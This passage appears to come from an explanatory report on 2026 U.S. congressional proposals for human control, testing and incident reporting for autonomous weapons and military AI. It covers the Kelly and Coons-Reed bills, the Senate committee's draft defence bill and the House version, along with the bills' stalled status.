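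Such trials need many wrong marks. If operators approve none of 100 wrong marks, their true approval rate for wrong marks could still be as high as about 3%. If only one mark in 20 is wrong, testers need about 2,000 marks to collect 100 wrong ones, so they will usually have to plant some wrong marks.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, comes close to requiring tests of the operator and machine together. Within 18 months, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to publish standards that include benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". The bill doesn't specify what the benchmarks should measure, so a single accuracy score could satisfy it. It would also require retesting after a significant software update or change of surroundings, and regular checks that crews can identify targets without the machine.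 Operators would have to have a way to report doubts about a weapon or its screen without fear of reprisal.

### What the Senate committee proposed, and where it stands

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision and let people intervene or end an attack. They would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

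Most of these rules concern stopping a weapon or investigating its use later. They would help when a communications link fails or the tracking jumps off the target, but a stop control doesn't help an operator who wrongly believes the target is an enemy. In Liang's account, the committee asks for records of how the machine chose a target but does not mention what the operator saw. Kelly's and Schiff's bills would also record the operator's actions, though neither mentions the pictures the operator saw or how long the operator viewed them.

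The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to Liang. Both bills contain exceptions that matter for armed robots. Kelly's bill provides for supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", which would let a maker argue that a weapon designed to run without supervision doesn't need any. The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), keeps much of Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised weapons used against sudden or massed attacks, so it would probably not cover a turret that shot down drones by itself while someone watched.

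The Coons-Reed bill would also treat a review as valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". Extending a review to variants is risky for a recogniser, because two turrets that differ only in their cameras could easily count as similar, and a new camera can sharply reduce the recogniser's accuracy. The bill also calls for monitoring changes in surroundings and data, which might catch the problem once the weapon was in use.

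Enforcement would fall largely to the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year cuts that office's funding by two-thirds. Experts also doubt that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is clear enough to enforce. Tsotniashvili, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), called the provision a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable it might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

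The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. The guidelines could apply to the separate programs that list targets, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, so the idea has support in both chambers.

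None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, with 60 needed. Democrats blocked it over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, not over the weapons rules. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the Senate had not taken up the bill since and that staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still described the bill's support for the new Autonomous Warfare Command as uncertain, which suggests the talks had not finished.

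If Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the committee largely followed, is in line to chair the Senate committee.
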